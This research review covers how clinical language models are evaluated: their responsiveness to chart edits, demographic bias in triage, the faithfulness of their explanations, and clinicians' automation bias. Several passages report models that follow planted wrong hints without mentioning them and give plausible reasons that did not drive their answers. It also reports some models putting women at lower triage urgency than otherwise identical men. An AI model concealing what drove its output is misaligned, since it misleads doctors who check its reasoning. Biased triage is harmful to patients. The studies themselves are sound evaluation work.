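|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Another exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection (MedMCQA, from India) | 0.21 |

Clinical shorthand was the hardest style for all four models, and many real notes are written in it, so Mishra and colleagues' description of the probes as largely robust to style is generous for hospital use. Training on a mixture of styles recovered about 0.06 of the loss. On 84 questions written by real patients, the probes reached 0.695 and 0.680 with the two larger models but only 0.606 and 0.542 with the smaller ones.

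A fixed alarm threshold would have worked badly. For one model, the best cut-off by the Youden index ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the text. The probes' raw probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.34, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.135. These results come from small models and mostly exam questions, so probes on larger models or real clinical notes could do better or worse.

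### Changing a fact that should matter

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, May 2026) tested whether treatment recommendations follow the facts in a patient's chart. The charts came from 224 cases that cancer specialists had discussed at tumour boards, meetings where they agree on treatment. Software edited one kind of fact at a time. For example, it changed a tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, after which the model should no longer recommend trastuzumab, a drug that targets the HER2 protein.

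Turk wrote down the correct change for each edit before running the models. Another LLM then compared the recommendations for the original and edited charts. It gave 1 point if the recommendations changed correctly, ½ if the model only acknowledged the new fact or made only part of the correct change, and 0 if the recommendations did not change. The six models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

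| Edit | Number of edits | Worst to best average score |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier treatment has failed | 269 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| A tumour marker is reversed | 129 | 0.33 to 0.52 |
| Tumour markers are deleted | 80 | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| Past surgery is added or removed | 306 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| All edits, including 5 to cancer stage | 789 | 0.31 to 0.47 |

Turk also scored how well each model's recommendations for the unedited charts matched the specialists' consensus. GPT-5 ranked first on this measure and fourth on responsiveness, while Grok 4.20 ranked last on this measure and first on responsiveness. With only six models, the overall tendency for the two rankings to run in opposite directions could easily be chance (p = 0.36). GPT-5.4 is a clearer example of why both tests are useful. Its match with the specialists was about average (0.575), but it was the least responsive model and remained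 so when Claude Opus 4.7 graded every model.

The low scores for surgery are harder to interpret than Turk's description of a "universal safety blind spot" suggests. Three medical professionals checked 100 of the scored edits and flagged 37 as medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 surgery edits they saw. Some edits gave a patient with widespread cancer an operation meant to cure it. In other charts, the software could delete the record of an operation while later notes still called the patient "post-op". A model that sensibly ignored such an edit scored 0. Scores stayed low on the 20 coherent surgery edits, but each model had only one to five of these. Surgery edits make up 39% of the total, so their low scores pull down every model's overall score.

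The LLM grader's average scores were close to the professionals', but it agreed poorly with them on individual cases. On surgery edits, the grader's mean score was 0.10 and the professionals' was 0.09, yet kappa between the grader and the professionals' majority was only 0.16. On deleted markers, the means were 0.30 and 0.33, and kappa was 0.07. Averages can match even when graders credit different answers. If two graders each credit 10 of 100 answers but only two of those are the same, their averages are identical and kappa is 0.11. Over all 100 checked edits, the grader and the majority gave the same score 69 times, and kappa was 0.46. Kappa among the professionals ranged from 0.40 to 0.72. Turk therefore treats the results as evidence about groups of cases, not about whether a model handled a particular patient correctly.

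Letting the models look up sections of the chart themselves helped somewhat. On 100 surgery edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.27, the best result. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05, even though it opened mostly the same sections as the other models.

### Changing a detail that should not matter

Demographic tests usually report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when, say, a man becomes a woman. Some of those answers would have changed anyway. If a model recommends an opioid with probability p, two runs on the same patient disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for two versions of a patient,

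expected flip rate = average rerun disagreement + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 60% of runs for a man and 40% for an otherwise identical woman. Two runs on the same patient will disagree 48% of the time, and a run on the man will disagree with a run on the woman 52% of the time (the expected flip rate). A serious disparity of 20 percentage points adds only 4 points to the flip rate, which is easy to miss. The disparity is much clearer from the direction of the flips, since only the man gets the opioid in 36% of pairs and only the woman does in 16%.

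In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 9,346 cases built from Boston emergency records, with invented first names. Five models assigned each patient one of five urgency levels at temperature 0. The last column below is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did.

| | Flips after gender swap | Flips with name, age and gender removed | Women disadvantaged : men disadvantaged |
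|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews treat any flip rate above 5% as more than random variation, but they measured rerun variation only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%. The middle column suggests that the 5% limit is too low for other models. With name, age and gender removed, the two versions of a patient should be nearly identical, yet DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped about as often as they did with those details included, or more often. Most of their flips are probably due to instability, not gender. Gemini's flips are mostly a response to the gender swap, which also changed the patient's name.

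DeepSeek nevertheless had the clearest bias. When its answers flipped, it put the woman lower in about 770 pairs and the man lower in about 360, a net disadvantage for women equal to 4.4% of all pairs. Telling the model to ignore demographics hardly changed the ratio between these two counts (2.12). Removing name, age and gender brought the ratio to 1.00 but somewhat reduced agreement with the human triage levels. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek's flip rate to 57.5%.

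In 2025, Mahmud Omar's group ran the largest demographic test by number of outputs, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises. Nine LLMs assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions, and produced 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients with the same clinical details, and they recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients. Random variation tends to cancel out over so many cases, so it can't explain a sixfold difference.

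Flip rates are weaker evidence of bias when a study doesn't report how often answers change on an identical rerun. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic phrase changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. Some versions changed more than 60% of the answers from one model, OpenBioLLM, which may reflect that model's general instability more than bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) switches sampling off to reduce this problem. Even then, any added phrase might change the answer in a borderline case, so a test also needs a meaningless phrase for comparison.

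Tests on pain treatment offer some evidence that racial and gender bias in LLMs has decreased. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended treatment differently by race and gender. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* also cites a study in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 mostly recent models in 24 configurations on 56 pain cases (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*). They either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

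The result is more certain for pain ratings, where any difference was smaller than one point out of ten, than for opioid recommendations. The first part of the study, which tested four open models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in those recommendations. The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. For the same White male patients, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

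## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An LLM can give the same answer every time and attach a convincing reason that had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Doctors use the stated reason to check the answer, so a false reason can direct them to the wrong evidence. For example, if a model flags sepsis and cites a high lactate level, the doctor will look at the lactate, even if the model actually copied a nurse's suspicion from the notes.

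### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names what actually produced the output. With either kind of explanation, the answer can be right or wrong. The table gives an invented case for every combination, each with an LLM that flags a patient for sepsis and a clear true source for its answer.

| Explanation | Right answer | Wrong answer |
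|---|---|---|
| Plausible and faithful | The model cites high lactate and low blood pressure, which drove its answer. The patient has sepsis. | The same findings drove its answer, but the patient is bleeding internally. |
| Plausible but unfaithful | The model cites lactate and blood pressure but copied "possible sepsis" from a nurse's note. The nurse was right. | The model did the same, but the nurse was wrong. |
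| Faithful but implausible | The model cites blood tests ordered at 3 a.m., and the hour did drive its answer. Staff ordered them because sepsis was making the patient worse. | The hour drove its answer, but the tests were routine. |
| Neither | The model cites the patient's blood group but copied the nurse's note. The nurse was right. | The model did the same, but the nurse was wrong. |

A reader can judge from the text alone whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians rate three chatbots' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. On a scale of 1 to 5, the chatbots averaged between 4.0 and 4.1 for logical consistency and between 3.5 and 4.0 for medical accuracy. The study treats the physicians' ratings as a measure of faithfulness,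 but the physicians saw only the text and could not tell how the chatbots had produced it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list four requirements for faithfulness. Each stated step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning, the reasoning must disclose every critical factor, and it should be sound by normal standards such as logic. They say soundness is not strictly required, but they also include it among four jointly necessary properties. Soundness is better left out, because an accurate account of bad reasoning is still faithful, and a doctor would want to see it.

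### Written reasoning and SHAP values

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, as it did in the intensive-care study of gpt-oss-120b, and still not be faithful, because something it leaves out, such as a diagnosis that a colleague suspected, may have influenced it.

If a model gives its reasons after its answer, those written reasons cannot have produced the answer. They may still correctly describe how the model reached it, but the model generates that description separately. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it got the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

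A model can also state what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives the example of a model saying it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. Anyone can test such a claim by running the model again with the changed value. The claims were usually correct, but the changes were much larger than necessary. If 135 would have been enough to change the answer, a patient who aims for 110 has a needlessly hard target. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that finding a change that would alter an answer is a different ability from explaining the answer already given.

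SHAP, which the comparison of GPT-5.3 with XGBoost used, produces numbers instead of sentences. It starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the patient's data one item at a time:

SHAP value of an item = average change in the prediction when that item is revealed, over all possible orders

Suppose the average predicted risk of death is 10%. Revealing only a patient's high lactate raises it to 20%, only the low blood pressure to 30%, and both to 60%. Lactate adds 10 points if it is revealed first and 30 if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, 20. Blood pressure adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The average risk and the two SHAP values add up to the prediction, 10 + 20 + 30 = 60.

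Unlike written reasons, SHAP values are always derived from the model's actual behaviour, but they can still mislead. In the example, lactate raises the risk by 10 points alone and by 30 alongside low blood pressure, but its SHAP value is 20, which is wrong for both situations. This happens because SHAP gives each feature one value and adds the values together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP as fitting a simple linear model to a complicated one.

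Correlated items cause another problem. Suppose a model uses only creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and predicts a 30% risk when it is high and 10% when it is normal. Half the patients have high creatinine, and the same half have high urea, another kidney measure, so the average prediction is 20%. If the software estimates unknown items from similar patients, revealing a high urea level raises the prediction to 30%. Urea and creatinine are then each credited with 5 of the 10 percentage points, although the model never uses urea. The software can instead fill in unknown items at random from all patients, which correctly gives urea zero. But this means running the model on combinations that no real patient has, and a model that uses both items may give odd predictions for those.

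Exact SHAP values also require a prediction for every combination of items. Eighteen items have 262,144 combinations, and a clinical note with hundreds of words has far more, so software has to estimate the values from a sample of combinations. As Afolabi and colleagues point out, even an exact value indicates which inputs moved a prediction but not what association the model has learned, and readers can mistake it for human-like reasoning.

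### Deleting the cited evidence

The most direct test of a written reason is to take away the evidence it cites:

1. Ask the model for an answer and its reasons, each tied to a passage in the case.
2. Delete one of those passages and ask again.
3. Repeat this for every reason and count how often the answer changes.

Afolabi and colleagues did this in March 2026 with 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question, and the researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a marker. They also tested adding hints to the end of the questions, and the last two rows cover those tests.

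| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Deletions that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Deletions that spoiled a right answer | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Deletions that corrected a wrong answer | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Wrong hints followed | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned a wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

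About nine in ten deletions did not change the answer. Deletions also corrected wrong answers more often than they made right ones wrong, which Afolabi and colleagues take as likely evidence that the reasons were unfaithful. This comparison is weak evidence because the models had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly. The difference was clearly greater than chance only for ChatGPT.

Repetition in the case descriptions may also explain the low rate of changed answers. In the study's published example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest a rare immune disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The researchers deleted the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information.

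Even a clean deletion can fail to reveal a reason that matters. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever at least two of three findings are present, and a patient has all three. Deleting any one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test counts all three as irrelevant, whereas SHAP's averaging would give each a third of the credit. A tester has to delete several findings together to reveal their effect. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one reason at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons matter.

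In September 2026, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Only 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited were necessary, in the sense that deleting them changed the answer. The researchers go further and argue that accuracy, consistency and consensus are misleading signs of faithfulness. They give these results:

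- Deletions changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones.
- The more consistently a model gave the same answer in ten runs, the less often a deletion changed it (a rank correlation of −0.47).
- Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 9%.

The results for accuracy and consistency may reflect stability more than faithfulness. Some answers would have changed on a rerun with nothing deleted. Bolla and colleagues do not subtract this variation, so it could account for much of the 23.3%. It would also make inconsistent answers look more faithful than consistent ones. On the questions where MedGemma's answers varied most, 90% of deletions changed its answer. Correct answers tend to be more stable, and easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer, so a low faithfulness score on them does not indicate bad reasoning.

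The result for consensus is even weaker. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%, depending on the model. Lists from two different models overlapped about as much as lists from the same model. The measure probably reflects differences in wording and in which of many relevant findings a model happens to list.

In the worked example, GPT-4o-mini concluded that a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Three of its five concepts counted as necessary, including DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland. The syndrome does not appear in the published summary of the case, and the gland appears only indirectly, in an answer option about its hormone. Deleting a diagnosis that the question never mentions leaves the question unchanged, so something else would have to cause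 any change in the answer.

Both studies therefore support only the conclusion that a model's answer often does not depend on a particular finding it cites. To show that the cited findings matter no more than others, a study would also have to delete passages the model did not cite and rerun the original question as a control.

### Planting a hint

Deleting evidence tests the reasons a model gives. To check for reasons it leaves out, a tester can add a hint that points to a wrong answer and look for cases where the model switches to that answer. In those cases the hint almost certainly caused the switch, so a complete explanation should mention it.

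Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the prompts. When the hint was wrong, accuracy fell from 87–91% to 13–26%. ChatGPT and Gemini never mentioned a wrong hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it in 80% of cases whether it mentioned it or not. The researchers searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed less explicit mentions.

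A subtler cue had almost no effect. The researchers put three solved examples before the question, all with the correct answer at position B. When the correct answer to the test question was elsewhere, the models chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases.

A model that takes its answer from a hint should not justify it with a detailed medical argument, even though the prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to discuss the hint. Following an explicit hint can itself be reasonable, since a user who states the correct answer may well know it. Hospital records contain many such hints. A referral letter may mention "likely pneumonia", for example. If the model adopts this diagnosis and cites the patient's cough and fever, it appears to confirm the referring doctor's opinion independently when it has only repeated it.

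### Editing a fact and corrupting the reasoning

A tester can also change a clinical fact and see whether the reasoning takes it into account. Xu, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on four collections of medical questions in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026). In one example, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

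For edits to age, sex, severity or the presence of a symptom, the researchers recorded whether the reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. They could do this only for the 11 open models, because they had not stored the commercial models' reasoning. These are the results for 10,615 edits:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
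| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The headline figure of 72.9% depends little on how the researchers detected a mention, since an LLM that judged the reasoning by its meaning put it at 74.3%. The rate ranged from 26% to 96% across models. BioMistral had one of the two highest rates, but its reasoning averaged only about 21 words, which left little room to mention anything.

The unchanged answers were mostly appropriate. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither saw a clear case for a different answer. Xu and colleagues therefore rely on the reasoning, which they think should reflect a clinically meaningful change even if the answer stays the same. That is reasonable when acute disease becomes chronic, but less so when a patient's age changes in a question where age is irrelevant. In that case the model did not cite the age, as we would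 expect of a faithful explanation, because the age did not affect the answer.

The more troubling cases are the 16.6% of edits after which the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the fact that had been changed. Answers changed after 19.5% of edits overall, so these cases make up 85% of the changed answers. Some of these answers may have changed because of the rewording itself, since across the whole study clinically meaningful edits changed answers hardly more often than harmless ones. Either way, a doctor who read the reasoning would not learn why the model had changed its answer. The two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful.

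Xu and colleagues also removed the answer from the end of a model's reasoning, altered the rest and let the model continue. The alterations included cutting the reasoning short, deleting a step, changing a number and swapping two steps. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. In nine open models, asking for reasoning did not improve accuracy over asking for the answer directly.

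This is decent evidence that the models could answer the questions without their written reasoning. It does not prove that the reasoning had no effect, because the models could still see the question and solve it again or correct the altered reasoning. Some alterations were trivial, such as changing a number by one, and average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change.

The open models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger and newer models may behave differently. Xu and colleagues call reasoning decorative if it does not drive the answer, and they distinguish this from reasoning that misdescribes what drove it. Decorative reasoning can still help a reader check an answer.

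All three studies used exam questions. Such questions give a few findings chosen to point to one best answer, whereas a patient's record is long, repetitive and sometimes contradictory. A model may need its written reasoning more when it has to reconcile conflicting notes, or it may have more hidden cues to copy. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that evaluations of clinical reasoning covered faithfulness least well. They identified only one clinical study that tested it by deleting evidence, and that study used multiple-choice questions.

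### The dispute over chain-of-thought

The medical studies use methods developed in a longer debate about language models in general. Barez and colleagues recount its early stages. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by putting the correct option in the same position in every solved example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues deleted steps from models' reasoning and found that the answer often stayed the same. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted answers in prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

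From this evidence, Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer without further verification. They suspect this is partly because a language model carries out many calculations in parallel, while written reasoning can follow only one line at a time. If several routes lead to the same answer, the text may describe only one. They also worry that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers that used chains of thought relied on them as a true account of the model's reasoning.

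Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones, since any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. They ran hint tests on general knowledge questions, mostly with small models, and at least 80% of the explanations from those models failed. They then replaced the failed reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so the reasoning had affected the answers even though it did not mention the hint.

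In their most informative experiment, the researchers tested whether a hint affects the answer only directly or also through the model's written reasoning. They gave a model the original question without the hint, along with the reasoning it had written when the hint was present. The hinted answer still became more probable, so the hint had worked partly through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

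This refutes the idea that the reasoning was only an afterthought, but it should not reassure a doctor, because it means a hint can change the whole argument without leaving any sign a reader could notice. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models sometimes mention a hint if they get more attempts, though a doctor normally reads only one explanation. With 16 attempts, one small model mentioned a professor's suggestion at least once in about 90% of cases. The other two stayed below 50%, and more attempts hardly helped any of the three when the hint was in the question's metadata.

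Mayne and colleagues make a more positive case with a different test. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar patients. An LLM classifies a patient, for example as having heart disease or not, and explains why. A second LLM then predicts the first one's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

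score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 6/20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Among the seven datasets, three of them medical, the score was highest for diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%).

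So the explanations do contain information about how the models behave, but much of it does not come from a model's special access to its own workings. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from another company's model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The explanations also misled all five predicting models in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In the breast cancer data, this happened most often when the patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy.

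The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues want to keep using them for communication and monitoring. Barez and colleagues also accept that on hard problems the written reasoning may be a necessary part of the calculation. For medicine, the main difficulty is that the positive evidence concerns averages, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. Mayne and colleagues warn that their score may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

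### What a doctor can do with an unfaithful reason

Barez and colleagues discuss a model that finds the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can still use it by checking whether the cited findings are in the record and whether they support the diagnosis. If both are true, the argument is good regardless of how the model reached its answer.

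A model may give a medically sound explanation but have relied on something else, so the doctor cannot infer that it will recognise the disease in the next patient with the same findings. The patient's insurance or ethnicity may still have affected the answer. The doctor also cannot treat the answer as a second opinion if the model may have copied an opinion it was given.

A convincing reason is weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives a convincing reason for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Then 81% of the answers with a convincing reason are right, compared with 80% of all answers, so a doctor learns little from a reason without checking it.

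Exact quotations make it easier to check the model's reasons against the patient's record. A hospital can require the model to quote a passage from the record for every reason, as Afolabi and colleagues did with their exam questions, and simple software can confirm that the passage exists. This catches invented findings and saves the doctor from searching the record. It doesn't catch quotations taken out of context, such as "fever" from a note that reads "no fever since Tuesday", or show when the model has left out evidence against the diagnosis. A hospital could reduce the risk of such omissions by also asking the model for findings that count against its answer.

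A quotation does not reveal what drove a model's output, although a survey cited in *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists grounding in retrieved documents, along with SHAP and chains of thought, as a way to explain a single output. Afolabi and colleagues' models quoted the question word for word, yet deleting the quoted text left their answers unchanged about 90% of the time. Citations serve a doctor better than free-form reasoning because the doctor can verify them, not because they are more faithful.

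If a hospital needs to know exactly why a patient was given a particular risk estimate, it can calculate the risk with a simpler model. Barez and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly, rather than explanations added to opaque ones. In logistic regression, each item adds its value times a fixed coefficient to the log-odds, so the list of contributions is the calculation itself. An LLM could still extract the items from the notes, as in the appendicitis system described earlier, and the doctor could check each value against the text. The coefficients would still reflect associations in past patients, which may have causes missing from the record.

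## What clinicians do with the output, and which cases the model should leave to them

A common answer to the faults described so far is that the model only advises. A clinician makes the decision and will catch the model's errors before they reach the patient. This argument has three premises:

1. The clinician forms a view of the patient without relying on the model.
2. The clinician notices when the model is wrong.
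3. The clinician overrules it in time.

The main threat to all three is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. But accepting the recommendation is often the right choice, so a fair test has to count the errors that the model's advice prevents as well as those it causes.

### Forming an independent view

Clinicians often turn to LLMs on subjects outside their own field. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) covers 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical questions. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of all questions concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026)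 reports that 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, and that the share was highest in emergency medicine. Physicians who had graduated within the past ten years used the platform most relative to their numbers.

A doctor who asks about an unfamiliar field is less able to question the answer. The study measured only use, so it can't show how often the answers were wrong or whether doctors followed them. Doctors also rarely asked for a diagnosis, so the figures are only a rough guide to how they would use a classifier. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

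A hospital could require doctors to record their own opinion before they see the model's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this order in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 that compared its opinion with the doctor's. One group saw the model's opinion from the start, and the other saw it only after answering with the usual resources, such as PubMed and Google. Graders who did not know where each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

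| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the model's | 82% |
| Model's answer first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Chance could explain the difference between 82% and 85%, although the group that saw the model's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors' decisions therefore did not improve on average when they committed to an answer before seeing the model's. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the model's answers, so their trial does not show whether committing first protects doctors against wrong advice. The 75% comes from the second group's initial answers, so part of that group's gain may be due to looking at the case twice.

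The model's opinion was not independent either. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers in with the case, and the model was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases per group, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the doctor's answer, and in 3% when it had not. A doctor could easily mistake such agreement for confirmation, so a hospital that wants an independent second opinion has to send the model the case without the doctor's view.

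### Noticing that the advice is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how predictions from an image model, not an LLM, affect clinicians' diagnoses. The 457 clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Their accuracy was 73.0% without the model. The model's standard predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points.

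The harm from biased advice was about four times the benefit from standard advice. If both effects carried over to a hospital, the model would do more harm than good once more than about a fifth of patients received biased predictions, because at that point the harm (0.2 × 11.3) and the benefit (0.8 × 2.9) are both about 2.3.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% and the other group scored 84.9%, a difference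 of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment.

If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger. Both groups had access to advice, so the trial does not show that partly flawed advice is worse than none.

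Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

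Clinicians may be as confident when they follow a wrong suggestion as when they follow a right one. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when a support system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy.

Other studies found little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an image model gave pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an error. Harm was rare partly because the model made few errors to adopt. In a trial in ordinary practice, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software could not distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's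 help from other doctors' notes. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors could have followed a few wrong suggestions without changing the overall pattern.

### Citations, explanations and probabilities

The previous section recommended quotations because a doctor can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well doctors do this. They asked 46 physicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, 16 exam questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the LLM's answer and could change their own.

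Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at first.

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
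| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Even after recording a correct answer, physicians gave it up in 15 of 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one. A passage can describe the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Trusting passages that seemed supportive was still reasonable on average, because the model was right on 93% of questions where most raters found a supportive passage, compared with 66% of the others.

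The 35% is imprecise because it comes from only 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found the model's answer persuasive may have been more willing to judge the passage supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

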